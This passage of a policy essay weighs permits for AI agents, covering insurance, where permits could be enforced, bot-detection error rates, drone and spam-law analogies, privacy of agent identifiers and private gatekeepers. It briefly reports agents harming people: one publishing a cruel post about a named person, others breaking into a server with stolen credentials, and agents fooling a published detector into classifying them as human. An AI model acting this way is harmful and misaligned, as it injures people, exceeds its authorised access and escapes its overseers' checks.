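Insurance helps in the example because the operator's premiums reflect the cost of the whole harm. If the harm were certain to be traced to the operator, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $100,000 a year for a careless operator (if the 1% is an annual chance) and $20,000 for a careful one. The operator would then have the full $80,000 incentive to take care, provided the insurer checks that it does. If all operators paid the same premium, insurance would remove the incentive altogether.

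An operator with $1 million would not buy this cover voluntarily. Care and insurance together would cost it $40,000 a year, while going without both would cost it $10,000 on average, because victims would bear the rest. The law would have to require insurance, as California does when it makes companies testing self-driving cars prove they can pay $5 million. In this example, $5 million of cover would be enough, because care would save the operator $40,000 if tracing were certain.

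Some insurers now cover agents and others exclude them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies were not designed for most of the harm that agents do online, since they mainly cover injury and physical damage, and the standard wording does not count electronic data as physical property. An operator therefore can't assume that an ordinary business policy covers its agent. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to offer cover, through a start-up called Armilla, for claims against companies whose AI tools make mistakes. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard.

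Insurers have good reasons to be careful. They have few past claims on which to base a price. Unlike house fires in different cities, failures in identical copies of an agent can share a cause, so one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

If insurance became compulsory, insurers would decide who could run an agent. They would ask for test results, set conditions and refuse bad risks, much as a permit authority would, but with their own money at stake. They might revise their conditions faster than a government office would when a new model came out. But they would have little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim, such as an anonymous operator's attack or a £20 loss that nobody sues over.

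## Could a permit rule be enforced?

An insurer can refuse to cover a careless operator, and an authority can refuse them a permit, but the operator can still run an agent at home. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a language model and a free agent program such as OpenClaw, and run both without telling anybody. The model's developer can't recall it afterwards. The operator can copy one agent a thousand times, and may live in a country that has no permit rule or won't help foreign investigators. A travel company with a legal department will apply for its permit and pay the fee, but a fraudster or a stalker won't, so the authority could end up knowing only about the agents that least need watching.

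Refusals might even make agents harder to monitor. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that when organisations block agents from approved systems, the agents and their users move to unapproved ones, where nobody logs what they do. It adds that hobbyists and open-source projects lack the staff and tools that large companies use to manage agents' credentials. Some of them might therefore break a permit rule by accident.

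The objection is right about a determined person with a downloaded model, but it probably overestimates how many agents no outsider could stop. An agent on a private machine may still depend on a commercial model. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw on the researchers' own laptops, with Anthropic's Claude choosing its actions. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) tested three open-source agents running on an OpenAI model. These tests don't show what most hobbyists use, but in both, the model's provider could have cut the agents off by closing an account.

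Running thousands of copies also takes more computing power than most people have at home. Fayolle and colleagues point out that agents cost more to run than simple scraping programs, which for now limits large-scale use to operators with money, though the researchers expect the cost gap to narrow. Large operators usually have suppliers, and a law could require those suppliers to ask for a permit.

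### Five places to check

| Who would check | What it can see | Agents it would miss | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The customer's account, and the text and screenshots sent to the model | Those using downloaded models | Low for a permit number on each account, high for reviewing what each agent does |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computer and how much traffic leaves it | Those on private machines or with foreign hosts | Low per customer, but an agent looks much like other software |
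| Payment network | The payer, the seller and the amount | Those that buy nothing, or that enter a customer's own card number | Low, because it already screens payments for fraud |
| Content delivery network | Requests to every site it serves | Those visiting other sites, or resembling people | Low for a signature, high if it has to guess |
| Large platform | Logins, purchases and everything else a visitor does there | Those that stay away, or pass as customers | Affordable for Amazon, not for a small shop |

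Model providers have the most direct control, since an agent can't choose its next step without a model. But a provider often can't tell from an account whether the customer is building an agent, a chatbot or a translation tool, so it would have to rely on what the customer declares. If an operator uses several providers, each may also see only part of the task.

Cloud hosts would find it easier to enforce a permit rule on companies that offer agents as a service. Fayolle and colleagues found these agents the easiest to recognise from outside, because each service runs its copies on very similar machines. They identified ChatGPT's agent every time from technical details of its encrypted connections alone. Enforcing the rule on an ordinary rented server is harder, because the host doesn't normally look inside it.

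*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Visa and Stripe have both launched payment services for agents. Either company could ask for a permit number before setting up an agent's wallet. The Lisbon agent would then need a permit to buy its ticket with one of these wallets. But if the woman gave it her card number instead, the payment would look like hers.

A few content delivery networks, companies such as Cloudflare that relay websites' traffic, could enforce a permit rule across a large part of the web. Fayolle and colleagues cite a figure that Cloudflare alone served 22.7% of websites in May 2026. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that most of the top million sites use networks that can detect bots.

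Far fewer sites seem to use that ability. *Broken Gates* (2026) looked for four bot-defence services on 350,174 home pages and found at least one on about 10% (35,786). The true figure is probably higher, because sites tend to put these defences on login and sign-up pages. Kang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block bots.

Turning on a site's defences may not stop agents either. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven agents to a test site with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots turned on. Six completed their tasks, and Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. Wang and colleagues did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

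Large platforms know their customers better than any network does, and can compare a customer's current behaviour with years of earlier visits. Even so, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse but could not block Perplexity's Comet. Small sites lack the data and staff to do this. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a standard file listing what agents may do on a site, leaves out enforcement partly because many smaller sites could not meet a strict requirement.

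### Ten thousand agents in a million visits

If agents don't declare themselves, someone has to distinguish them from human visitors. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 10,000 from undeclared agents and 990,000 from people. A detector that catches 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human visits would flag 9,500 visits by agents and 9,900 by people each day.

The detector classifies about 99% of visits correctly, but more than half the visits it flags are human because people outnumber agents 99 to one. At that ratio, a small error rate among people produces as many flags as a high detection rate among agents. Catching every agent would barely help, since the detector would flag 10,000 agents and the same 9,900 people. Different assumptions would change the result a good deal.

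| Agents' share of visits | People wrongly flagged | Agents caught per day | People flagged per day | People as a share of all flagged visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

Whether such a detector is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. Showing 9,900 people a puzzle is a nuisance, but refusing to sell them a ticket would cost an airline a lot of money. No authority could fairly use evidence that is wrong half the time to fine someone for running an unlicensed agent.

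Recent studies report much better detectors than this one, but mostly under favourable conditions. Fayolle and colleagues combined clues from the network address, the encrypted connection and the browser, and were 99.3% accurate at telling six agents apart from each other, from older automation tools and from people. Using only the address, they were 59.6% accurate. Agents running on a user's own machine were the hardest to spot, and some got past every defence the researchers tried. But the human visits all came from the researchers' two laptops, so the study can't show how often the method would flag members of the public as agents.

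Wang and colleagues had a better human sample. They compared 56 students with seven agents at booking a flight, shopping online and posting in a forum. Their detector measured how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, along with details of their browsers. The agents' pointers, for instance, jumped straight to whatever they clicked instead of moving across the page as people's do. The detector was almost perfect on tasks it had seen before.

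The detector did worse on an unfamiliar task. Trained only on shopping and forums, it scored 0.63 on flight booking when it used behaviour alone, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. Adding the browser details brought the score back up to 0.97. Both scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, which might not matter for a permit check. The detector needed about a minute of observation to reach its best performance, and most of the agents finished a task within three minutes.

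The sample is also too small to establish how often the detector flags humans by mistake, which is the most important number in the calculation. Wang and colleagues tested the detector on a fifth of their data, or about 110 human sessions. Even if it flagged none of them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, the detector would flag nearly 27,000 people every day on the site with a million visits.

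Speed is a problem for other methods too. Kang and colleagues identified six agents with 100% accuracy in their own set-up, but the score was just over 60% after only three requests. A site that wants to block agents as they arrive has to decide at about that point.

Older detectors have a different weakness. Their designers expected every visitor to be either a person or a simple bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors of this kind. Three misclassified between 30% and 39% of agents as human, while the fourth caught every agent. The detectors they retrained with "agent" as a third category also caught every agent. But every agent session came from Claude controlling Chrome through one common automation tool, and the detectors were recognising traces of that tool. The human data came from people solving puzzles meant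 to keep bots out, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, which may have made the two groups easier to separate.

None of these results will hold indefinitely. By November 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) had shown that agents could make the published version of Wang and colleagues' detector classify them as human.

### Drones with digital number plates

The United States has already tried to make many small, cheap machines identifiable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its Remote ID rule for drones at the end of 2020. According to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*, nearly all drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds must now broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and owners who don't comply face fines or licence suspension. The signal also gives the position of the pilot's controls or the take-off point. To comply,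 owners can buy a drone with a built-in transmitter, attach a separate module, or fly only in approved areas.

Full enforcement began in March 2024, but a year later many registered owners still had no Remote ID equipment on record. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, gives the agency's figures for April 2025. That month, 50% of commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% of recreational registrations (139,166 of 456,169) listed Remote ID equipment.

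These figures count equipment that owners have listed, and don't show how many drones were broadcasting in flight. Some registrations that list no equipment may belong to drones that nobody flies any more. But the figures leave out owners who never registered, so compliance among all drone owners could be even lower.

Most of the compliance came from manufacturers. About four in five of the commercial registrations with Remote ID had it built into the drone. Only about 9% of all commercial registrations, and 7% of recreational ones, listed a module the owner had added. If people running AI agents behave similarly, an identifier that the developer builds in and switches on by default will be used much more widely than one that each operator has to install.

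Police can pick up a drone's signal with an ordinary phone, but only if they are close by. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that sensors received the signal reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten. Only the FAA can match the broadcast number to a registered owner, and it gives the name to authorised police and security officials on request. Flights typically last less than 35 minutes, so the drone may have landed by the time the FAA answers.

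No national network combines these detections. The larger follow-on study used 166 sensors at 64 locations, which could detect only drones flying nearby (DroneXL, 2026). Commercial drone companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that a broadcast signal can't supply the live, networked data that advanced flights need (GAO, 2024). Police also had to wait until 3 December 2026 for the Justice Department to clarify which drone-detection tools they can use without breaking surveillance laws, and they still have few approved ways to stop a drone, according to *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026).

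An agent's identifier would have some advantages over a drone's. Any website could read it from any distance, and software could check it against a register in a fraction of a second. But a drone's signal includes the pilot's location, so an officer who receives it can walk over to the pilot. An unregistered agent leaves at best an internet address, which may belong to someone else.

### What reduced false senders in email

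Email offers a longer record of a law aimed at anonymous software. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect in January 2004. The law prohibited false sender details and misleading subject lines in commercial email, and required a postal address and a working way to opt out. It did not ban unsolicited commercial email, as the legal news service Out-Law pointed out. The worst offenders could face fines of $6 million and five years in prison.

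Legitimate companies mostly complied with the CAN-SPAM Act. The FTC found that 89% of the online retailers it studied honoured opt-outs, according to Multichannel Merchant. The law's effect on other senders is less clear. In its December 2005 report to Congress, the FTC cited figures from the filtering company MX Logic that put spam at 67% of email over the past year, down 9% from the year before. But studies by anti-spam companies found that 62% more spam was being sent, according to BetaNews' *FTC Claims CAN-SPAM Act Works* (2005).

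Both could be true if the total amount of email was growing. People could also have been seeing less spam because filters caught more of it. Mark (2005) reported in *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* that the FTC admitted better filters might explain more of the improvement than the law did. *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act*, an expert report for the agency, concluded that the law helped people and internet providers block unwanted email if the senders obeyed it. Agent permits face a very similar objection, that they would depend on operators obeying the rules.

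Spammers who ignored the rules were hard to catch. After more than 60 cases involving spam, the FTC listed three hurdles: finding the sender, proving that the sender was legally responsible, and collecting money from them. Much of the spam came from computers abroad even when the person behind it was in the United States, according to the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, and the FTC had little authority to work with other governments. Investigators would face the same problem with an American who rents a foreign server for an agent.

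Congress had also asked the FTC to plan a national register of people who didn't want commercial email, modelled on its successful list for telephone calls. In 2004 the FTC advised against creating the register before there was a way to authenticate where messages came from. It concluded that without authentication, a register would fail to reduce spam and might increase it. An agent register would list senders rather than recipients, but it too would be of little use if nobody could tell who had sent something.

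Large email providers eventually supplied that missing step. In sender authentication, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its email and a public key for checking its signatures. The receiving provider can then check whether a message came from that domain, much as an airline could check an agent's signed request.

After Google began requiring some form of authentication for email sent to Gmail users, unauthenticated messages fell by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). From February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to meet stricter rules, including offering an easy way to unsubscribe. Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages as a result, and 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a post by Valimail, which sells authentication. In November 2025, Google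 began rejecting more of the email that breaks its rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

These numbers measure unauthenticated email, which isn't the same as spam, since a spammer can rent a domain and authenticate it properly. The drop was also small compared with what filters already blocked. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day before the 2024 rules. A fall of 265 billion in a year is about 0.7 billion a day, which is only about 5% of that number even if every missing message had been spam.

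False sender details had been illegal since 2004, but the FTC had to find the culprit before it could act. Authentication let Google refuse a message without knowing who or where the sender was. Legitimate businesses complied because they badly wanted to reach Gmail's users.

A website can't completely copy Gmail's approach to authentication. Email normally comes from a server that somebody set up to send it, so Gmail can expect that person to configure authentication. But ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so an airline that refused every unsigned request would lose nearly all its customers.

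### Closing doors to unlicensed agents

A permit rule can work without catching every unlicensed agent if operating without a permit makes an agent much less useful. The AI AGENT Act relies on the same idea when it rewards registration with access to large platforms. A travel company needs to take payments, rent servers and deal with airlines, so it would apply for a permit if its suppliers demanded one. A foreign company that wants British customers would have a similar reason to apply, even if British courts can't reach it, because it needs to take those customers' card payments.

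Permit checks would work best where everyone already has to give a name, such as when opening a bank account or renting a large amount of computing power, because nobody there has to guess whether the applicant is a person or a program. The extra cost would be fairly small, but the rule would give the companies doing the checking a lot of power.

On ordinary web pages, a successful permit scheme could make detection less worthwhile. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 agents visiting the example site get permits and identify themselves. The detector catches 1,900 of the remaining 2,000 but still flags 9,900 people, so 84% of the visits it flags are human. A higher proportion of the unlicensed agents would probably be malicious, but the site would inconvenience about five people for each agent it caught.

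Some of the worst harms don't require access to anything valuable. An agent on a home computer can publish a cruel blog post, as Scott Shambaugh's attacker did, or send threats from a free email account. An agent that breaks into a server with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would bypass a permit check. A permit check wouldn't stop a hijacked agent either, because its permit would be genuine.

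A thief committing fraud has to move money at some point, which gives banks a chance to notice, but stolen cards and accounts are in somebody else's name.

The authorities could rely only on ordinary police work after the harm when a private person runs a downloaded model and doesn't need customers. A government could go further and restrict which models developers may publish for download. That rule would govern publishing models rather than running agents, and it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

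## What would permits cost in privacy, openness and competition?

A permit rule that determined offenders can evade would still bind everyone else. It would end the practice of connecting programs to the internet without asking permission, which produced much of the web. Students and staff at the University of Illinois released the Mosaic browser that way in 1993. In 1996, Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive, and two Stanford students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began work on the crawler behind Google. *Endgame for the Open Web* (Dash, 2026) describes the principle as the freedom to create with whatever tools you have and share the result with anyone in the world, without permission.

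These programs did cause trouble. In their 1998 paper on the search engine, Brin and Page wrote that their crawler had connected to more than half a million servers, which brought them many emails and phone calls, some from website owners who had never seen a crawler before. The crawler also tried to crawl an online game and filled it with garbage messages. Brin and Page found this easy to fix, but they discovered it only after downloading tens of millions of pages, and they thought it practically impossible to test a crawler without running it on a large part of the internet. An authority that required proof of safety before launch would have asked for evidence they could get only by launching. The stakes were lower, though, because a crawler that annoyed people and wasted server time was less dangerous than an agent that can empty somebody's bank account with their password.

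The principle has always let anyone send out a program without approval and let any website refuse to serve it. A permit rule would require approval to send one out, but websites would remain as free to refuse as they are now.

### The case for anonymous programs

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, expresses the worry in the title "Will the Open Internet Survive the War on Bots?" The group's website carries a coalition letter asking New York's governor to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. The letter argues that "deanonymization threatens the core of the open web" and that it does nothing about the strain AI crawlers put on servers or the income they take from publishers. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) quotes the letter and adds that a company that gives its name and then requests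 pages 10,000 times a minute would comply with the New York bill.

They also list other users whom such laws would affect, besides the journalists and researchers who need to work without announcing themselves. The Internet Archive's crawlers have saved more than a trillion pages. Disability advocates have used automated tools to check over a million websites for features that shut people out. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, adds the programs that fetch a headline and picture when someone shares a link. Most of these tools follow fixed instructions, so a permit rule confined to AI agents would in principle exempt them. But websites might struggle to distinguish them from AI agents, and their developers may well add language models to them.

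Bailey and Vartanian think compulsory identification may also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Few people would want to be on a list of those who had asked. A state register of everyone who sends an agent to read public pages raises a similar problem. The precedent is less useful against a permit for agents that buy things, since governments license many kinds of commerce, and it doesn't restrain private companies such as Amazon. An earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues against weakening free speech protection to allow broader bot-labelling laws, even if some bots go unlabelled as a result.

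EFF goes further and objects to some voluntary identification. It supports the part of the Web Bot Auth group's work that would protect sites from overload. But it warns that once sites can reliably identify bots by their signatures, they can block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. Sites that admitted only preapproved bots could charge for approval, and archivists, researchers and start-ups might not be able to afford it. Sites have used their power against critics before. EFF points out that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on its platform.

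EFF is right only if a voluntary signature becomes compulsory in practice. The Web Bot Auth draft says that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, but companies that sell bot protection may not treat it that way. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, sorts bots into "good" or "verified" ones and "bad" or "unverified" ones, so a student's harmless new program would start in the second group.

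The Internet Archive's experience also supports EFF's argument. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit its access, according to figures from the journalism site Nieman Lab, which Techdirt reported in June 2026. The publishers object mainly to AI companies, which they fear will copy their articles from the Archive. So a well-known non-profit has lost access because of what others might do with its copies, and it was easy to block because it was easy to recognise.

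However, anonymous bots can also make the web less open. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that AI crawlers already make sites slower and more expensive for people to use. *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era* (Jackson, 2026) blames a rise in abusive bots for the puzzles and compulsory logins on websites. Jackson works for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has started an initiative with Cloudflare and other browser makers to find less intrusive defences. A site that can't tell which bots are harmless has a reason to make everyone log in, and a login reveals more about a human reader than a bot's signature would.

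### A record of who authorised what

Konstantinos Komaitis, a specialist in internet policy, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI accountability, want to keep the internet open but argue in Tech Policy Press that agents need a new "authority layer". This set of connected standards would show who authorized an agent, what it may do and whether that person has withdrawn permission. Parts of it already exist in protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that companies will keep building compatible protocols without a shared way to hold someone accountable.

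Suppose the Lisbon agent hires a second agent, which uses a third company's browser to book the wrong hotel. Even if signatures showed exactly what each of them did, the companies might still blame one another. Komaitis and Chowdhury therefore ask who will decide how to divide responsibility, and what choice users will have when powerful companies make that decision. They also want people to be able to change agents, so that nobody depends on one company for access to the internet.

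Unlike a permit, an authority layer needs the user's permission rather than the state's. The agent could prove that the woman in Leeds had let it spend £200 without any official knowing about the agent. This seems to suit ordinary purchases better, since the seller mainly wants to know that somebody will honour the order. EFF's objection still applies, because if every large site expected the layer, agents without it would be shut out. A record of what people authorised would also reveal what they wanted, which can be very private.

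### Three errands in one week

Suppose the woman in Leeds is thinking of leaving her husband. Her agent reads a clinic's page about counselling, finds out how to open a bank account in her name alone, and looks up what a family lawyer charges. She hasn't given any of the three websites her name, but the law requires her agent to carry a permanent identifier, 7F3A, and each site stores it with the record of the visit.

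Each site has a record of one errand. A data broker that buys all three sets of records can match the identifier and see that the same agent ran all three errands. An advertising company with code on all three sites could make the same connection without buying anything. If the agent later uses 7F3A to order shoes in her name, the shop can connect her name to the identifier. Anyone who then combines the shop's records with the others will learn who has been asking about divorce.

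Websites have been able to track people for decades using cookies, small files stored in their browsers. People can delete cookies, and Safari and Firefox restrict those used for tracking across sites, but people couldn't delete an identifier that the law required them to present.

How much privacy a permit takes away depends largely on who holds it. If a company with millions of customers holds it, all its agents can present the company's identifier, and the clinic learns only that one of those customers visited. An identifier shared by 12 customers would protect them much less. So far, the charter for the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group covers authenticating agents and leaves authenticating users out of scope. Even so, someone who runs OpenClaw at home would be the only person using their permit, so its identifier would point to them. People who run their own agents to keep their affairs away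 from large companies would therefore lose the most privacy.

Website operators want more than the company's name so that they can block one abusive customer of a shared agent without blocking all the others. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's answer, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code that stands for one user's account and lets a site act against that user alone. Its effect on privacy depends on whether the clinic and the bank receive different codes. If they receive the same one, they can compare it as they could compare 7F3A, even though it contains no name.

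Payments can link errands as well. The payment protocol x402 had handled more than 75 million transactions by December 2025. It shows which user authorised an agent as well as which company runs it, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The proof is a signature from the user's digital wallet, recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is usually public. This gives the seller good evidence that the customer agreed. But if the woman pays the clinic and the lawyer from one wallet, anyone who knows which wallets belong to those two businesses can see both payments.

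### A different number at every site

The usual remedy is to give the agent a separate pseudonym for each site. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, has offered such "pairwise" identifiers for years. One way to make them is to give the user a secret number and calculate

pseudonym = H(secret, site's domain name),

where H is a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same output but that nobody can feasibly run backwards.

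| Site | With one permanent identifier | With pairwise pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 7F3A | 91C0 |
| Bank | 7F3A | D45E |
| Lawyer | 7F3A | 2B17 |

The clinic sees the pseudonym 91C0 whenever the agent returns, so it can remember the agent's preferences or ban it. The clinic and the bank learn nothing by comparing 91C0 with D45E, the pseudonym the bank sees. (Real pseudonyms would be much longer.)

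A registry that stores everyone's secret can still find out who a number belongs to. Given the clinic's domain and the number 91C0, it repeats the calculation with each registered person's secret until one result matches. With 50 million people, this might take an ordinary computer a minute or so. The registry doesn't need a list of anyone's visits to do this, and a thief who stole the 50 million secrets could use the same method to identify the visitors in any site's records.

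The private register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in *AI Frontiers* would issue pairwise pseudonyms. It could also keep a profile of each agent, including its model, the tests it has been through and what its owner has authorised it to do. A neutral party would hold sensitive details in escrow until a legal process after harm required their release.

The profile could undo some of the protection. If the clinic and the lawyer both ask for it, and both see an unusual model with a £175 spending limit that expires at noon on Thursday, they can guess that they are dealing with the same agent. If the clinic asks the registry whether 91C0 is genuine, the registry also learns that one of its agents is dealing with the clinic. Cryptographic methods can avoid this by letting an agent prove that it belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. The IETF draft on anonymous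 bot authentication is an attempt at this, but it carries a warning that it has not yet had significant security analysis. A pseudonym also stops protecting the woman's identity once the agent enters her name, email address or card number.

Pseudonyms also make it harder to hold people to account, because they stop shops from linking their records of a thief, just as they stop the clinic and the bank from linking theirs of the woman. Suppose an agent cheats 10,000 small shops out of £20 each. Each shop sees one bad customer with a number that no other shop has seen. If they all complained to the registry, it could add up the complaints and suspend the agent's owner without naming anyone. The registry could then shut a person out of every participating site at once, so it would need to give that person a hearing.

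Victims would also have to persuade a court to order disclosure. Scott Shambaugh might have thought that worthwhile, but he would have waited months while the agent's post about him stayed online. The registry could instead offer to forward messages to the owner. Shambaugh could then have first asked the owner to take the post down, without learning who it was, and gone to court only if the owner refused.

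### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried something similar with people. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone posting a comment, normally by checking their name against their resident registration number, which Koreans keep for life. The rule first covered sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 those with more than 100,000. People could still post under a nickname, but the authorities could find the name behind it, much as they could with a pseudonymous agent.

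The rule was meant to reduce abuse, and the benefits were modest. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% a year later. Daegon Cho, who studied posts on a leading discussion forum in 2011, reported more positive results. He found that abusive behaviour fell, particularly among the heaviest users, and that participation dropped at first but recovered.

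Meanwhile, websites were holding a great deal of personal information. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of roughly 50 million people. The real-name rule wasn't the only reason Korean companies collected such data, but it gave them a legal reason to keep doing so.

In 2009 Google turned off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube rather than check users' names, but users could restore them by choosing another country in their settings. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and held that the restriction on anonymous speech outweighed the benefit.

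The evidence concerns insults, and a rule for agents might work better against fraud, because tracing the culprit can recover the victim's money. The breach is more directly relevant to agent permits. Hadfield and colleagues' design would improve on the Korean one by keeping names away from the websites, but it would concentrate them in the registry and its escrow. Several competing registries would limit the damage from one theft, although a fraudster could then look for the least strict one.

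### Permission from private companies

Agents already need permission to use parts of the web, and companies grant it. eBay's user agreement bars agents that place orders without human review unless eBay has expressly permitted them. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that online businesses are developing similar policies and that some users still get around them.

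Cloudflare's programme for "signed agents" has wider effects because so many sites use its network. To join, a company must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and have a minimum volume of traffic, according to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. Cloudflare removes an agent from the list if its traffic drops off and restores it when the traffic returns. Agent Community describes this as both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. The volume requirement is a problem for newcomers, who may need to be listed before they can get enough traffic to qualify.

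Cloudflare's announcement named the first members as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own remote browser product joined the category on the same day, so Cloudflare decides whether to admit companies that compete with it. That conflict of interest may attract some suspicion, though it doesn't show that Cloudflare has treated any of them unfairly. Browserbase welcomed the scheme as something like a passport for agents.

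Each site can still block a signed agent on Cloudflare's list or allow one that Cloudflare hasn't approved, but most small sites probably keep the default settings. An essay in Tech Policy Press objects to Cloudflare's one-click block on AI crawlers because the block depends on a list and a detection system that belong to Cloudflare, whereas robots.txt let site owners state their own wishes in public.

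Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots based on its own accusation and its own test. It published its evidence, but no outside body could hear the dispute and order Cloudflare to reverse its decision unless Perplexity went to court.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition that will take its ideas about agent identity to standards bodies. Rijo reports that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. The coalition's guiding principle is that a person and a website should have the same relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them. This could help users, because a shop that sells to them directly would have less excuse to refuse their agents. It could also lead shops to demand as much information about the person behind an agent as they would have about a logged-in customer.

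Card companies control access to payments, which is narrower but more valuable. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both rely on registration. The card network checks the company behind an agent and records its public key, and the agent then signs its requests so that shops can recognise it. An unregistered agent can still enter a card number, but banks may come to treat such payments as riskier.

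Mastercard's treatment of shops suggests what exclusion from a payment network can be like. It keeps a list, called MATCH, of businesses whose card accounts a bank has closed for reasons such as fraud, and other banks check the list before taking on a business. An entry normally lasts five years, and a business that thinks it was listed by mistake generally has to persuade the bank that added it to remove it. If the agent schemes develop in the same way, a start-up could be left unable to sell anything by a decision it can't effectively contest.

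### Would a public permit help or hurt small companies?

Permits tend to favour large companies because much of the cost is the same for any size of applicant. Suppose testing, paperwork and legal advice come to $250,000 a year. A company with 10 million users pays 2.5 cents per user, while a start-up with 5,000 users pays $50. The start-up also has to stay in business while it waits for a decision, and it is unlikely to have a seat on the committee that writes the standards. These burdens matter less for California's self-driving car permits, because every serious entrant in that industry already needs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas two people can build a useful agent in a few weeks.

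Europe's data protection law shows how a rule that applies to everyone can help the largest firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the law came into force in 2018. A week later, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They had mostly kept the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These effects had faded overall by the end of the year but lasted among advertising suppliers. A permit requirement could have a longer effect, because it keeps companies out altogether until they qualify.

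Fewer agents would also mean more power for the companies that make them. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, warns that a handful of AI platforms could become toll booths between businesses and their customers. He points to deals in which AI companies pay news publishers, and some of these deals also help the publishers appear prominently in the answers. Sine works for GoDaddy, which has its own reasons to want people to keep visiting websites. But if only five companies could get a permit for a shopping agent, every shop would have to stay on good terms with them.

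The best argument for a public permit is that private firms already judge small companies and owe them very little. A start-up may need to satisfy Cloudflare, Visa, Mastercard, eBay and Amazon separately, and some of them sell competing products. A public authority would have to publish its criteria, apply them to everyone, give reasons for refusals, and defend its decisions in court. Its approval could replace several private ones, and might help an unknown company more than a famous one, because shops will trust OpenAI without a certificate.

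This argument only works if the gatekeepers have to accept the permit in place of their own tests. Otherwise Cloudflare and Amazon could require it on top of those tests, and the start-up would need six approvals instead of five. Warner's AI AGENT Act would deal with this by combining registration with a right of access to large platforms, since registration alone would not restrain Amazon.

A legislature could restrain gatekeepers without licensing any agents. It could require a company that controls access to a large share of the web, or to card payments, to publish its rules for agents, explain each refusal and let an independent body review it. A 2019 European regulation placed similar duties on online marketplaces that suspend the businesses selling through them. Cloudflare could still remove agents that deceive its customers, but it would have to justify a volume threshold that keeps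 out honest newcomers. The review body would need to see the evidence behind a removal. Companies that detect bots have good reason to keep some of their methods secret, so the body would probably have to hear parts of these disputes in private.

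## Which agents could be singled out for a permit?

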